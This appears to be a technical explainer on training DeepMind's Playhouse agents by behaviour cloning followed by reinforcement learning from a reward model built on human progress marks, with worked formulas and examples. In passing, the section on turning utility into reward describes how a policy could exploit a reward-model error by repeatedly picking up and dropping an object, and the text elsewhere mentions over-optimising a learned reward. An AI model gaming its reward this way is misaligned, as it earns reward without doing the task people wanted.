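# Combining behaviour cloning with reinforcement learning from a learned reward

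## Why agents are first trained to imitate and then to seek reward

Behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning are two ways of training a neural network to act. In behaviour cloning, the network learns from recordings to do what people did. In reinforcement learning, it acts by itself, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. Many systems use behaviour cloning first and then reinforcement learning. Where nobody can write a program that computes the reward, engineers train a second network, called the reward model, on human judgements and use its output, called the learned reward, instead.

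Engineers who combine the two methods have to decide whether to keep training on the imitation objective once reinforcement learning starts. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) kept it for the simulated-house agents presented in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### The Playhouse

The simulated house is the Playhouse, a 3D video-game environment with randomly arranged rooms, furniture, toys and household objects. Two players move through it as avatars and type messages to each other. One player, the setter, gives an instruction or asks a question, and the other, the solver, carries it out or answers. At first people played both roles to produce recordings, and later an agent took over as solver.

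DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2021), in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, recorded about 310,000 five-minute episodes between people, close to three years of play. Setters, the people giving instructions, often worked from a loose prompt, such as to ask for something to be lifted, and made up the wording and details themselves. This produced 778,808 different instructions. The team kept 34,399 episodes out of training for testing. Instructions set aside this way are called held-out instructions.

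The reward cannot be programmed because the language is unrestricted. To score a request to set a cup down near someone, a program would have to handle every way of phrasing the request and every way of fulfilling it, and would need a definition of "near". Even the automatic checks the team wrote for a handful of simple tasks were hard to get right. An agent asked for a colour could lose marks for a reasonable answer, since "blue", "cyan" and "sky blue" may all be right. It was also unclear how high a solver must lift an object for it to count as lifted, especially if the object is a table. Correcting the check for counting tasks later changed the measured score by up to 30%. When the team went on to use scripted checks of this kind as rewards, the 2022 agents trained on them did well on the scripted tasks but poorly with people.

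### Policies and behaviour cloning

An agent chooses its actions using a policy, a function that gives a probability to each action based on what the agent has observed so far. Here the policy is a neural network. It is usually written $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t})$, where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $o_{\le t}$ is everything observed up to then, and $\theta$ is the network's adjustable weights. A Playhouse solver observes small colour images and text, and its actions include moving, turning its view, grabbing, producing words and doing nothing. If the instruction is "pick up the cup" and the cup is in front of the solver, a policy might give probability 0.6 to grabbing, 0.3 to stepping forward and 0.1 to doing nothing.

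Behaviour cloning (BC) is supervised training that raises the probability of the actions humans took. For a batch of $B$ recorded stretches of play, the loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L}^{BC}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\sum_{t} \ln \pi_\theta(a_{n,t} \mid o_{n,\le t}).$$

The behaviour cloning loss is minus the sum of the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the human's actions, averaged over the batch. Suppose the human grabbed the cup. Before averaging, that step adds about 0.1 to the loss if the policy had given grabbing a probability of 0.9, and about 3 if the probability was 0.05.

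The formula comes from a more general measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q] = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical, and otherwise its value can depend on their order. Suppose people at a doorway turn left 90% of the time and right 10%, while a policy turns each way half the time. The divergence from the human distribution to the policy's is 0.37, and in the other direction it is 0.51.

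In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group (2020) began by deriving the cloning loss from the divergence between the policy's distribution over episodes and the human one. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the environment's responses and the policy's choices, and taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms and the randomness of human behaviour do not depend on the policy's parameters $\theta$, so both drop out, leaving the log-probabilities that the policy assigns to the human actions.

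The 2021 Playhouse agent was trained by cloning alone. People who gave it instructions judged more than 70% of the interactions successful, about 75% of the success rate for human solvers.

### Compounding error

The cloning loss averages only over situations that humans got into, so it doesn't measure what the policy would do in others. But once the policy acts, its own actions determine what it observes next. A solver that turns slightly too far may end up facing a corner in a way no human solver did. It then has no recorded example of how to get out, so its next action is more likely to be wrong as well.

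*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how an imitating policy's mistakes can compound. If an episode lasts $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the demonstrator at a rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations the demonstrator visits, the policy's total cost can exceed the demonstrator's by as much as $\varepsilon T^2$. The bound grows with $T^2$ because a longer episode has both more chances for a mistake and more steps that each mistake can affect. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the excess would be at most $\varepsilon T$. With one error per thousand steps and episodes of 100 steps, the two figures are 10 and 0.1. Doubling the episode length raises them to 40 and 0.2. The excess cannot be more than $T$, the maximum total cost of an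 episode, so the full bound, as *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives it, is the smaller of $T$ and $\varepsilon T^2$.

Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy, DAgger. The learner acts, the demonstrator supplies the right action for each situation the learner reaches, and training continues on the enlarged dataset. If the demonstrator could recover quickly from the learner's mistakes, this brings the growth back to roughly $\varepsilon T$. However, DAgger needs a demonstrator available during training, and in the worst case, where recovery is impossible, it does no better than cloning.

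Later theory showed that the reward lost by cloning need not grow with the square of episode length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, the same kind used in the Playhouse. They assumed that the network can represent the demonstrator's policy. If the demonstrator is deterministic and the learned policy uses the same weights at every step, the lost reward grows only linearly with episode length, and it need not grow at all if the total reward available is fixed. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, quadratic growth is still unavoidable in general, unless mistakes are recoverable. The Playhouse does not obviously fall under the deterministic case, because people given the same instruction in the same room do not all do the same thing.

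Imitation can be worse in physical control, where actions are continuous quantities such as the torque on a joint. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the error of a simple, smooth imitator can grow exponentially with episode length in this setting, even in systems where small disturbances die out by themselves. More complex policies, such as those that output several actions at a time, can escape this result.

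Robotics researchers had already adopted that last technique, called action chunking, because it worked. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) examines a task in which a robot arm opens a drawer. Human demonstrators pause for several steps at the handle, perhaps to check their grip. A policy that acts only on the current image cannot tell how long the pause has lasted, so at each step it chooses randomly whether to wait or move. It departs from the demonstrations and ends up in states they do not contain. Over 90 simulated tasks, such policies succeeded 69% of the time, against 89% with chunking. The 2021 Playhouse agent similarly produced eight sets of movements for each new observation, and it did worse without this feature. Compounding error therefore depends a good deal on how the policy is built,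 and a cloned agent can be quite usable in spite of it.

Another limit of cloning, which better architecture does not fix, is that the loss gives every recorded step the same weight. Idling made up 69% of the Playhouse recordings on average, so most of what the policy copies is standing still, and the step where a hand grasps the right object counts no more than any other. Google DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) reports that imitation-based agents did not reliably take shortcuts or show more dexterity than an average human player.

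### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning helps with both problems. The policy is trained on rollouts, which are stretches of its own behaviour in the environment, so it gets practice in the situations it reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes. The reward also separates the steps that matter from those that do not.

The variety used in the Playhouse is the policy gradient. In its basic form it changes the weights in the direction

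$$\sum_t A_t \,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}),$$

where $A_t$, the advantage, is how much better things went after action $a_t$ than expected. Suppose the expected reward is 0.4. If the solver puts the ball in the box and collects 1, the advantage is +0.6 and its actions become more probable. If it drops the ball and collects 0, the advantage is −0.4 and they become less probable. The expression is close to the one for cloning. In cloning, the actions come from a human and each has a weight of +1. Here they come from the policy, and the weight can be negative.

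The reward model supplies the reward. A common way to train one is to show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, had a network give a reward to each moment, added up the rewards in each clip to get totals $R_1$ and $R_2$, and took the probability that a person prefers the first clip to be

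$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

With totals of 2 and 1, the predicted probability is 0.73. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded judgements. The Playhouse team used a variant in which raters marked moments of progress and error within a single episode.

### Why not start with reward?

Even if reward can teach a policy things that cloning cannot, training starts with cloning because an untrained policy almost never does anything worth rewarding. DeepMind's *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* works through this problem. A policy that succeeds once in 1,000 tries needs about 1,000 trials before a judge sees one success, and every verdict before that is the same. An instruction in the Playhouse recordings took 39 seconds on average, so a judge would watch nearly eleven hours of failure for each success.

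The group also explained this in terms of information. A judgement can provide at most as much information about behaviour as its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. At a success rate of one in 1,000, that limit is about 0.011 bits per judgement. At 70%, roughly the cloned agent's rate, it is 0.88 bits, nearly eighty times as much.

Judges could instead rank an untrained policy's failures and reward the less bad ones. The group accepted that this might give the policy some direction, but still expected long periods without improvement. To do well, a policy has to choose good actions in the situations that competent players reach, and an incompetent policy rarely reaches them. Cloning avoids this problem by training directly on those situations. The group concluded that human feedback becomes worth collecting only once there is a behavioural prior, meaning a policy that already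 responds to people in a broadly human way.

Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues support this argument, but only in some games. Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine games from preferences between clips, with and without human demonstrations. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where reward is hard to find by chance, agents without demonstrations made no progress. Demonstrations made no significant difference in about half of the games, and they made performance worse in *Enduro*, where the demonstrator played rather badly. The case for imitating first is strongest where random behaviour hardly ever succeeds, as is surely true of following free-form instructions in a house full of objects.

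The practice of training first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning continued after the agents of 2022. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) first trained a version of the Gemini model on data made up largely of human gameplay, from commercial games and from research environments that still include the Playhouse. The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks that came with a function to verify success, so the reward at that stage did not depend on a model of human judgement.

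### Three uses of demonstrations

Recordings of people can enter this kind of training at three points, and it is easy to credit one with the work of another.

They can initialise the policy. Cloning produces the starting weights, and reinforcement learning begins from there. This is the behavioural prior.

Demonstrations can help train the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues paired clips from the early agent with clips from the demonstrations and labelled the demonstration as the better one, which gave them more comparisons without extra human effort. In the Playhouse, the reward model started from the cloned agent's weights and kept its own cloning loss during training. Raters also marked episodes between two humans as examples of mostly good behaviour.

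Demonstrations can also supply a loss that still applies during reinforcement learning. In the Playhouse, this was the ordinary cloning loss on human recordings, added to the reinforcement learning objective with weights that set the balance. A cloning loss used this way is called the BC term. The Atari agents used a related loss that pushed the estimated value of the demonstrator's action above that of every other action by a fixed margin.

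The Atari agents show that using demonstrations to train the policy has a different effect from using them to train the reward model. In *Private Eye*, agents that started from demonstrations and kept the margin loss still did much worse with preference feedback than by imitation alone. This drop in performance disappeared only when demonstrations were also used to help label the reward model's training data.

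After initialisation, pure reinforcement learning no longer uses the recordings. The policy can then drift away from human-like behaviour, forget skills it had at the start, or over-optimise the learned reward, raising it without any further gain in what people want. The BC term can help prevent this. Another option is to penalise the KL divergence between the policy in training and a reference policy, which is a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. This penalty keeps the policy close to its own earlier behaviour, including its mistakes, while the BC term keeps it close to what people did.

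## How human judgements become a reward

The reward model of the 2022 Playhouse agents takes in everything the solver has seen and heard so far in an episode and outputs a running score, which the DeepMind team calls the utility. The reward at each step is the change in that score. The model learns the score from human raters, who mark progress and errors.

### Marking progress and error

A rater moves back and forth through a recording of the solver's view and the dialogue, marking moments as positive or negative. According to *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raters placed a positive mark when the solver completed an instruction or got closer to completing it, and a negative mark when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. If the instruction is to put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom, the solver can earn positive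 marks for picking up the duck, going into the bedroom and putting the duck on the shelf. It earns negative marks for picking up something else, wandering into another room or knocking things over. Raters also judged everything the solver said, and a sensible question, such as which of two balls the setter meant, counted as positive.

The raters made 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. At five minutes each, the episodes add up to roughly three and a half years of play. Each episode had 1.2 raters on average, so its marks are usually one person's opinion. The team recorded episodes between two people, episodes between a person and the agent, and episodes in which a second person watched the agent, took over when it failed, finished the task and then handed control back. Recordings of this third kind show the agent's mistakes together with their corrections.

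### Why compare moments within one episode

Asking people which of two clips is better, as in the Atari experiments, works when the clips are similar enough to compare. Two Playhouse episodes have different rooms, conversations and tasks, so it is hard to say whether a solver that fetched a lamp slowly did better than one that answered two of three questions. The team considered having people repeat the same interaction from the same starting point while the agent varied its part. But a physical robot's surroundings are hard to reset, and long interactions diverge even when they start the same.

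Numerical ratings of single episodes don't need a second episode for comparison, but their scale is arbitrary. The team instead treated each mark as a comparison between two moments in the same episode, one before the mark and one after. They assumed that the rater preferred the later moment if the mark was positive and the earlier one if it was negative. They called these judgements inter-temporal, after the economists' term for choices between outcomes at different times. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) groups them with reward sketching, in which a person draws a rough curve of how well an episode is going.

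Later robot experiments support comparing moments within an episode. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, started with a reward model trained to predict how far through a successful demonstration each image came. They then added human judgements about the same extra recordings, marking either which of two whole recordings was better or where progress stalled, fell back and recovered within a recording. On four simulated tasks, policies trained with the within-recording judgements averaged 36.7% success over the course of training. Policies trained with the whole-recording comparisons averaged 19.4%, about the same as with no added judgements. *Robometer* (2026) still compares whole recordings, but combines the comparisons with a progress label for every frame.

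Labels of this kind are also fairly quick to produce. In *ARM*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked people to label stretches of robot video as progressing, regressing or stagnant. An annotator labelled 250 samples in an eight-hour shift, compared with 100 when marking where each subtask began and ended. They used the resulting scores to weight demonstrations during cloning. The robot succeeded at folding a towel 92.3% of the time, compared with 78.5% using a reward model trained on subtask boundaries, although the model's architecture also changed.

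### The inter-temporal Bradley–Terry loss

Write $U(x_{\le t})$ for the utility the network assigns to an episode up to time $t$, where $x_{\le t}$ is all the images and dialogue so far. Training takes pairs of times $t_1 < t_2$ from the same episode, with utilities $U_1$ and $U_2$. The loss for a pair depends on the marks between the two times:

$$
\ell(t_1,t_2)=
\begin{cases}
-\ln \sigma(U_2-U_1) & \text{if all the marks are positive,}\\
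-\ln \sigma(U_1-U_2) & \text{if all the marks are negative,}\\
C\,(U_2-U_1)^2 & \text{if there are no marks.}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, and $C$ is a constant that sets the weight of the last case. The algorithm skips pairs with marks of both signs between them. (The equation in the paper's main text has the signs the wrong way round, so this version follows the pseudocode in its appendix.)

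The first two cases follow the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. This is the formula Ibarz and colleagues used for pairs of clips, since $\sigma(U_2-U_1)$ equals $e^{U_2}/(e^{U_1}+e^{U_2})$. Suppose the utility is 0 before the solver picks up the duck and 1.5 afterwards. The model gives a probability of 0.82 that the mark between the two moments is positive. A positive mark would add 0.2 to the loss and a negative mark 1.7.

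The squared penalty keeps the utility flat where raters marked nothing. Without it, the utility could rise or fall during an uneventful walk across the room, and the policy would receive a reward for that. But if a rater overlooks real progress, the network learns that it was worth nothing.

The loss depends only on differences in utility, so adding 10 to every value would not change it. The size of a difference depends largely on how predictable the marks are. If raters mark an event as positive nine times in ten and negative otherwise, the loss for that event alone is lowest when utility rises by 2.2. If they mark it as positive 99 times in 100, the best rise is 4.6. An event can therefore earn a large reward because raters agree about it, even if it matters little to the task. Reinforcement learning uses the sizes of Bradley–Terry scores, although Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) caution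 in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that these scores are meaningful only as an ordering of items like those compared in training.

Other ways of learning from relative judgements can leave the scale even less certain. When Nie and colleagues continued training on within-recording relations alone, using a loss that requires only a minimum gap between scores, the scores varied by an average of just 0.002 within a recording, far too little to serve as a reward. The Bradley–Terry loss discourages this collapse, because a gap of 0.002 gives a loss of about 0.69 per pair, the same as guessing.

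Skipping pairs with mixed marks can prevent the loss from comparing the beginning of an episode with its end. Suppose the solver picks up the duck, drops it, picks it up again and puts it on the shelf, and the rater marks all four events. Both kinds of mark fall between the beginning and the end, so the loss never compares them. Nor does it compare the beginning with the moment after the drop. The network has to learn from other episodes that a duck on the shelf is better than a duck nobody has touched. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of progress rewards for robots, notes that errors can accumulate when progress is inferred from a chain of local comparisons.

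### From utility to reward

Once the reward model is trained, the reward for each step is

$$r_t = U(x_{\le t+1}) - U(x_{\le t}).$$

With made-up utilities, the duck episode might go as follows.

| What has just happened | Utility | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The setter has given the instruction | 0 | |
| The solver picks up the duck | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| It drops the duck | 0.4 | −1.1 |
| It picks up the duck again | 1.5 | +1.1 |
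| It puts the duck on the shelf | 3.0 | +1.5 |

The rewards add up to 3.0, which is the final utility minus the initial one. This is true of any episode, because each intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t = U(x_{\le T}) - U(x_{\le 0}).$$

A solver that never dropped the duck would also have received 3.0 in total. When the solver drops the duck, it loses most of the reward it earned for picking it up. If each pick-up had earned a point and drops had no penalty, the solver could have collected points by lifting the duck over and over.

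In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that the best policy for a task stays the same when its existing reward is supplemented with one defined by the change in a function of the current state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) explains that an agent gains nothing from the added reward by going round a cycle of states.

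These results do not fully apply to the Playhouse reward. Its utility depends on the whole history, so it may not return to its old value when the room returns to its old state. In the table, the utility is 0.4 higher after the first pick-up and drop than before. That gain would be fair if the duck had landed nearer the shelf, but if the network added 0.4 every time, a policy could learn to exploit the error by picking up and dropping the duck repeatedly. Nie and colleagues also add the change in predicted progress to a separate reward for completing the task. The Playhouse agent has no other reward, so the utility is the only definition of success available to reinforcement learning.

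Training also discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.96 per step, so it does not maximise exactly the sum above. A gain of 1.5 followed ten steps later by a loss of 1.5 comes to about +0.5 instead of zero. Holding on to the duck keeps the full 1.5, so dropping it still gives a lower total.

All of this depends on the reward model detecting lost progress, which is still difficult. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators, including specialised robot reward models and general vision-language models, on 1,117 videos of real robots, and none tracked lost progress reliably. When shown pairs of images, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the stronger evaluators, identified 92% of rises in progress but only 36% of falls. The Playhouse reward model at least had examples of lost progress to learn from, because the raters explicitly marked drops and other setbacks.

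### What else the reward model learns

Fourteen marks in five minutes are not much from which to learn what a duck looks like or what "next to" means. The reward model therefore has the same architecture as the agent, with one extra output for the utility, and starts from the cloned agent's weights. During training, the team gave equal weight to three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{reward model}} = \mathcal{L}^{IBT} + \mathcal{L}^{BC} + \mathcal{L}^{CSS}.$$

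The reward model is trained with the inter-temporal Bradley–Terry loss and the ordinary behaviour-cloning loss on episodes between two people. It keeps the agent's action outputs for the behaviour-cloning loss. These outputs are not used to compute the reward, but training them provides a training signal for the layers shared with the utility output at every recorded step, including the long stretches without marks.

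The third is a contrastive loss, taken over from the cloned agent. As *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* explains, a small added network $D$ estimates the probability that an image and a piece of text come from the same episode. For an image $v$, its own text $l$ and text $l'$ from another episode, the loss is

$$-\ln D(v,l) - \ln\bigl(1-D(v,l')\bigr).$$

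If $D$ gives 0.9 to the true pair and 0.2 to the false one, the loss is about 0.33. The network can reduce this loss only by relating words to what is in view. The latest instruction stays in the solver's input until the setter says something else, so almost every step has text to match. The team found that both additional losses improved the reward model.

The team also made artificial examples of bad behaviour. For each episode, with probability 0.33, the training program replaced either the setter's instruction or the solver's words with those from another episode in the batch. For example, a solver might now put a duck on a shelf after being asked to count the chairs. Without such examples, a reward model might learn to reward picking things up whatever the instruction.

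Swapped instructions mostly teach the model to spot large mismatches. Liang and colleagues point out that when a robot puts the right object in the wrong place, the instruction stays the same and only one relation in the scene is wrong. In their tests, general vision-language models detected drops fairly well, but they detected wrong placements barely more often than expected from how often they reported falls overall. For such errors, the Playhouse model had to rely on its raters, whose guidelines listed putting the duck anywhere but the shelf as a negative event.

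The finished model gave sensible rewards in the episodes the team examined. When a setter asked for a row of yellow fruit, the reward rose as the agent picked up a yellow fruit and fell when it grabbed a red one. In another episode, the reward turned negative when the team replaced the agent's correct answers with wrong ones, though it was less negative for plausible answers than for incoherent ones.

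The team also tried an autoregressive version, which predicts the marks themselves. At each step, it gives probabilities for a positive mark, a negative mark and no mark, based partly on the mark at the previous step. To train the agent, the team sampled one of the three from these probabilities and used +1, −1 or 0 as the reward. Agents trained this way did better than the cloned agent but significantly worse than those trained on utility differences, even though the two reward models had the same initialisation, extra losses and artificial negatives. This may be because the autoregressive model has to predict the exact step of a click, while a click that comes a second late still falls between the two moments in most of the pairs that the Bradley–Terry loss compares.

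### Where the reward model is reliable

The Playhouse team described its reward model as local, meaning that its scores are useful only for behaviour close to that of the current policy. People can rate only what they have seen, and most of the agent behaviour they saw came from the behaviour-cloned version. As reinforcement learning changes the policy, the agent gets into situations that nobody has rated, so people have to annotate new episodes to keep the reward model accurate.

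The team also warned that the reward could make agents short-sighted. Raters tend to judge the current moment, and the loss treats every mark as equally important. An agent may then avoid an action that raters have often marked as a regression, even when it is the only way to reach the goal. For example, if the solver has to take the duck off the shelf to make room for something larger, removing it looks like a mistake. Discounting makes this worse, because a reward 100 steps away counts for less than 2% of its value. At the 2021 agent's rate of 3.75 observations per second, 100 steps take about 27 seconds, less than the 39 seconds an average instruction took in the human recordings. The team suggested collecting judgements over longer interactions, though the agent would then have less feedback to learn from.

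## The combined objective, term by term

Each update of the 2022 Playhouse agent adds a cloning loss, computed on recordings of people playing together, to a reinforcement learning loss, computed on new rollouts by the policy. The gradient of this sum updates a single set of weights.

### The network and its data

The DeepMind team started reinforcement learning from the weights of a cloned agent, a network with 71 million parameters. They added a value head, a small network that estimates how much discounted reward the solver will collect from now on. The policy gradient uses this estimate to determine whether an action turned out better than expected. Cloning does not use the value head, so it is the only part of the agent that starts reinforcement learning untrained.

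The policy has separate outputs for movement, which includes grabbing, and for language. The language output determines at each step whether the agent speaks and, if so, which words it says. Both outputs rely on the same image and text processing layers and the same memory.

Programs called actors step through episodes and send the results to another program, the learner, which updates the weights. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two types of actor. A dataset actor shows the network what the human solver saw in a recorded episode between two people. The network outputs probabilities for the next action, but the episode continues with the action the human took. With a setter-replay actor, the policy chooses the solver's actions and the reward model scores the result.

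Actors send their data in stretches of 50 steps, about 13 seconds of play. The learner combines 96 stretches from recordings with 96 from rollouts, so each update uses about 21 minutes each of human and agent play. This takes a lot of parallel simulation. The 2020 system, whose design the team reused, ran up to 16,000 recorded episodes and 8,000 live ones at once.

### Replaying a recorded setter

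A solver needs a setter to give it instructions. The team considered reinforcement learning with live people too difficult because most algorithms were too unstable and needed too much data, so they replayed setters from the recordings instead. The program picks an episode and rebuilds the Playhouse as it was at the start. The recorded setter then moves and types exactly as before, while the policy controls the solver. If the setter asked a person to put the orange duck on the shelf, the policy gets the same request and can try to fulfil it in its own way.

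A replayed setter cannot react to the solver. If the policy asks which ball the setter means, it gets no answer, or gets the answer to something the original solver asked. It therefore has little chance to learn from back-and-forth conversation. People playing the setter watched the solver to decide when to give the next instruction, so a policy that is slower than the original solver may receive a second request while still working on the first. A later instruction may also refer to a tower that only the original solver built. Finally, the policy can only practise the instructions that people recorded.

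A learned setter could avoid these problems, but its instructions have to make sense. In the 2020 system, one network learned to play both roles. Early in training its instructions were often impossible to carry out, so the group replayed human setters in half of the practice episodes. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* calls this helpful but not crucial. Even after training, only 69% of the coloured objects that the agent mentioned as setter were in the room, against 87% for people. (The human figure is below 100% partly because the automatic check did not recognise every colour word.)

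The 2022 team tried again with setters that were cloned from human setters and then frozen. Solvers trained with these setters did as well in live sessions with people as solvers trained with replayed setters. They did worse on a test made from episodes in which people had tried to challenge the agent, but equally well on a version with easier instructions. The cloned setters may have given too few difficult instructions, though the team did not test this directly.

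More recent agents can practise without a recorded setter. In *SIMA 2*, each reinforcement learning task starts from a saved game state with a written instruction. People explored from random game states and suggested tasks, and the team removed any task that a person could not finish in time. When the agent later taught itself in unfamiliar environments, Gemini models proposed the tasks and scored the attempts. The instructions no longer depend on the timing of an old episode, but a single instruction attached to a saved state does not let the agent practise conversation either.

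### Correcting for out-of-date rollouts

Rollouts are slightly out of date by the time the learner uses them. An actor copies the latest weights at the start of each 50-step rollout and keeps them until it ends, while the learner goes on updating. The actions therefore come from an older version of the policy, which makes the data off-policy.

The basic policy gradient assumes that the current policy chose the actions. Suppose the rollouts came from an older policy that, in some situation, grabs an object 80% of the time, while the current policy does so only 40% of the time. The rollouts contain twice as many grabs as the current policy would make, so grabbing has too much influence on the update.

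The Playhouse team corrected for this with V-trace, a method that Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) introduced in *IMPALA*. If $\mu$ is the older policy that acted and $\pi_\theta$ is the current one, V-trace gives each step the weight

$$\rho_t = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t})}{\mu(a_t \mid o_{\le t})}\right).$$

In the example, each grab gets a weight of 0.5, which cancels the excess. The probability of the alternative to grabbing has risen from 20% to 60%, a ratio of 3, but the limit reduces its weight to 1. Without a limit, an action whose probability had risen from 1% to 20% would get a weight of 20, and a few such steps could dominate a batch.

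The limit makes the updates less noisy but introduces some bias. In the example, grabs and non-grabs after weighting are in a ratio of 0.4 to 0.2, as if they came from a policy that grabs 67% of the time, which is between the older policy's 80% and the current policy's 40%. Espeholt and colleagues tried limits of 1, 10 and 100, and 1 worked best.

The same weights correct the value estimates. Write $V_t$ for the value head's estimate at step $t$, $r_t$ for the reward (the change in utility) and $\gamma$ for the discount, which is 0.96 here. With a limit of 1 throughout, V-trace can be written as

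$$A_t = r_t + \gamma v_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad v_t = V_t + \rho_t A_t.$$

Here $A_t$ is the advantage and $v_t$ is the target that the value head learns to predict. The calculation starts at the end of the stretch, where the target is the value head's own estimate, and works backwards. Suppose the reward is 0.5, the next step's target is 1.0 and the value head's estimate is 0.66. The advantage is then 0.5 + 0.96 − 0.66 = 0.8. The new target is 1.46 with a weight of 1 and 1.06 with a weight of 0.5, so an action that the current policy takes less often changes the estimate less.

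If the policy has not changed since the rollout, every weight is 1, and the target is the discounted sum of the rewards left in the stretch plus the value head's discounted estimate of the return after it. In the target for the first of the 50 steps, that estimate is multiplied by 0.13.

The correction made a large difference in the original experiments, in which Espeholt and colleagues trained agents on five tasks in a 3D environment. In a maze task, agents scored 229.2 with V-trace and 94.9 without any correction. In a fruit-collecting task, the scores were 43.8 and 16.1. The researchers also tried correcting the weight of each action in the policy update but not the value estimates. This did about as well as V-trace when the data were fresh. When half of each batch came from a store of older experience, it scored 204.8 in the maze task, compared with 250.8 for full V-trace.

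Out-of-date rollouts are now a familiar problem in training language models, because some responses take much longer to generate than others. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *COPC* that running generation and learning at the same time made each training step about 1.7 times as fast. They also compared correction methods on two small models. V-trace averaged 45.35 on mathematics tests, against 43.63 for the standard method PPO with no explicit correction for old data. On search tasks they were almost level, at 37.80 and 37.40.

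Hu and colleagues' own method, which scored 50.29 and 44.57, still corrects both the policy update and the advantages. Its policy update ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much. Without the correction to the advantages, the scores fell to 48.11 and 40.80. Hu and colleagues chose the strengths of the two corrections together, because loosening one could help or hurt depending on how strict the other was. V-trace is no longer the strongest choice in this setting, but its idea of correcting the value estimates as well as the policy update is still useful.

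### The full loss

The 2022 agent's loss can be written as

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}(\theta) ={}& \underbrace{1\cdot\mathcal{L}^{BC}_{\text{move}} + 5\,\mathcal{L}^{BC}_{\text{lang}} + 1\cdot\mathcal{L}^{CSS}}_{\text{human recordings}} \\
&+ \underbrace{0.5\,\mathcal{L}^{RL}_{\text{move}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}^{RL}_{\text{lang}} + 1\cdot\mathcal{L}^{V}}_{\text{rollouts}} \\
&+ 0.001\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{speak}}.
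\end{aligned}
$$

The first two terms are for behaviour cloning, one for movement and one for language. Their weights are 1 and 5 according to the paper's text, though its list of settings mistakenly labels both as language weights. The third term is the contrastive loss from the cloned agent's training, which trains the agent to tell whether an image and a piece of text belong together.

The reinforcement learning losses have the form

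$$\mathcal{L}^{RL} = -\sum_t \rho_t A_t \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}),$$

where the program treats $\rho_t$ and $A_t$ as fixed numbers when it computes the gradient. Movement and language share the same reward and the same value head. If the solver earns a reward for a correct answer, the movements it made while speaking become more probable too. Such coincidences should largely cancel out over many rollouts, but they add noise.

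The value loss $\mathcal{L}^{V}$ penalises the squared difference between the value head's estimate and the V-trace target. The discount of 0.96 gives a typical horizon of 25 steps, or nearly 7 seconds. The 2020 agents used a discount of 0.9 and acted 15 times a second, so their horizon was about two-thirds of a second. The 2022 settings also leave out the 2020 agents' small entropy bonus, an extra term that keeps a policy from becoming too predictable.

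DeepMind had already tested adding the two losses in 2020, on the task of putting a named object on a bed. The reward came from a network trained to tell human behaviour from the agent's. Agents trained on this reward without cloning never improved on their random starting point. Agents trained by cloning alone put objects on the bed but seemed to choose them at random. Adding the losses gave reasonable results, although cloning with additional losses for recognising objects and language did at least as well. The experiment supports including imitation somewhere in training, but because all of these agents started from scratch, it doesn't show whether a policy already trained by cloning still needs the BC term.

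### The penalty on deciding when to speak

The last term penalises the KL divergence between the current policy and the frozen cloned agent. The team found that only the component of the policy that decides when to speak needed this penalty, not movement or the choice of words.

With a weight of 0.001, the penalty is very small. Suppose the cloned agent speaks on 1% of steps, about once every 27 seconds, and reinforcement learning has raised this to 10%, or once every 2.7 seconds. The divergence is 0.07 or 0.14, depending on which policy comes first, so the penalty adds about 0.0001 to the loss at each step. This may still be enough, because the reward is close to zero on most steps and a small push in a consistent direction can add up over many updates.

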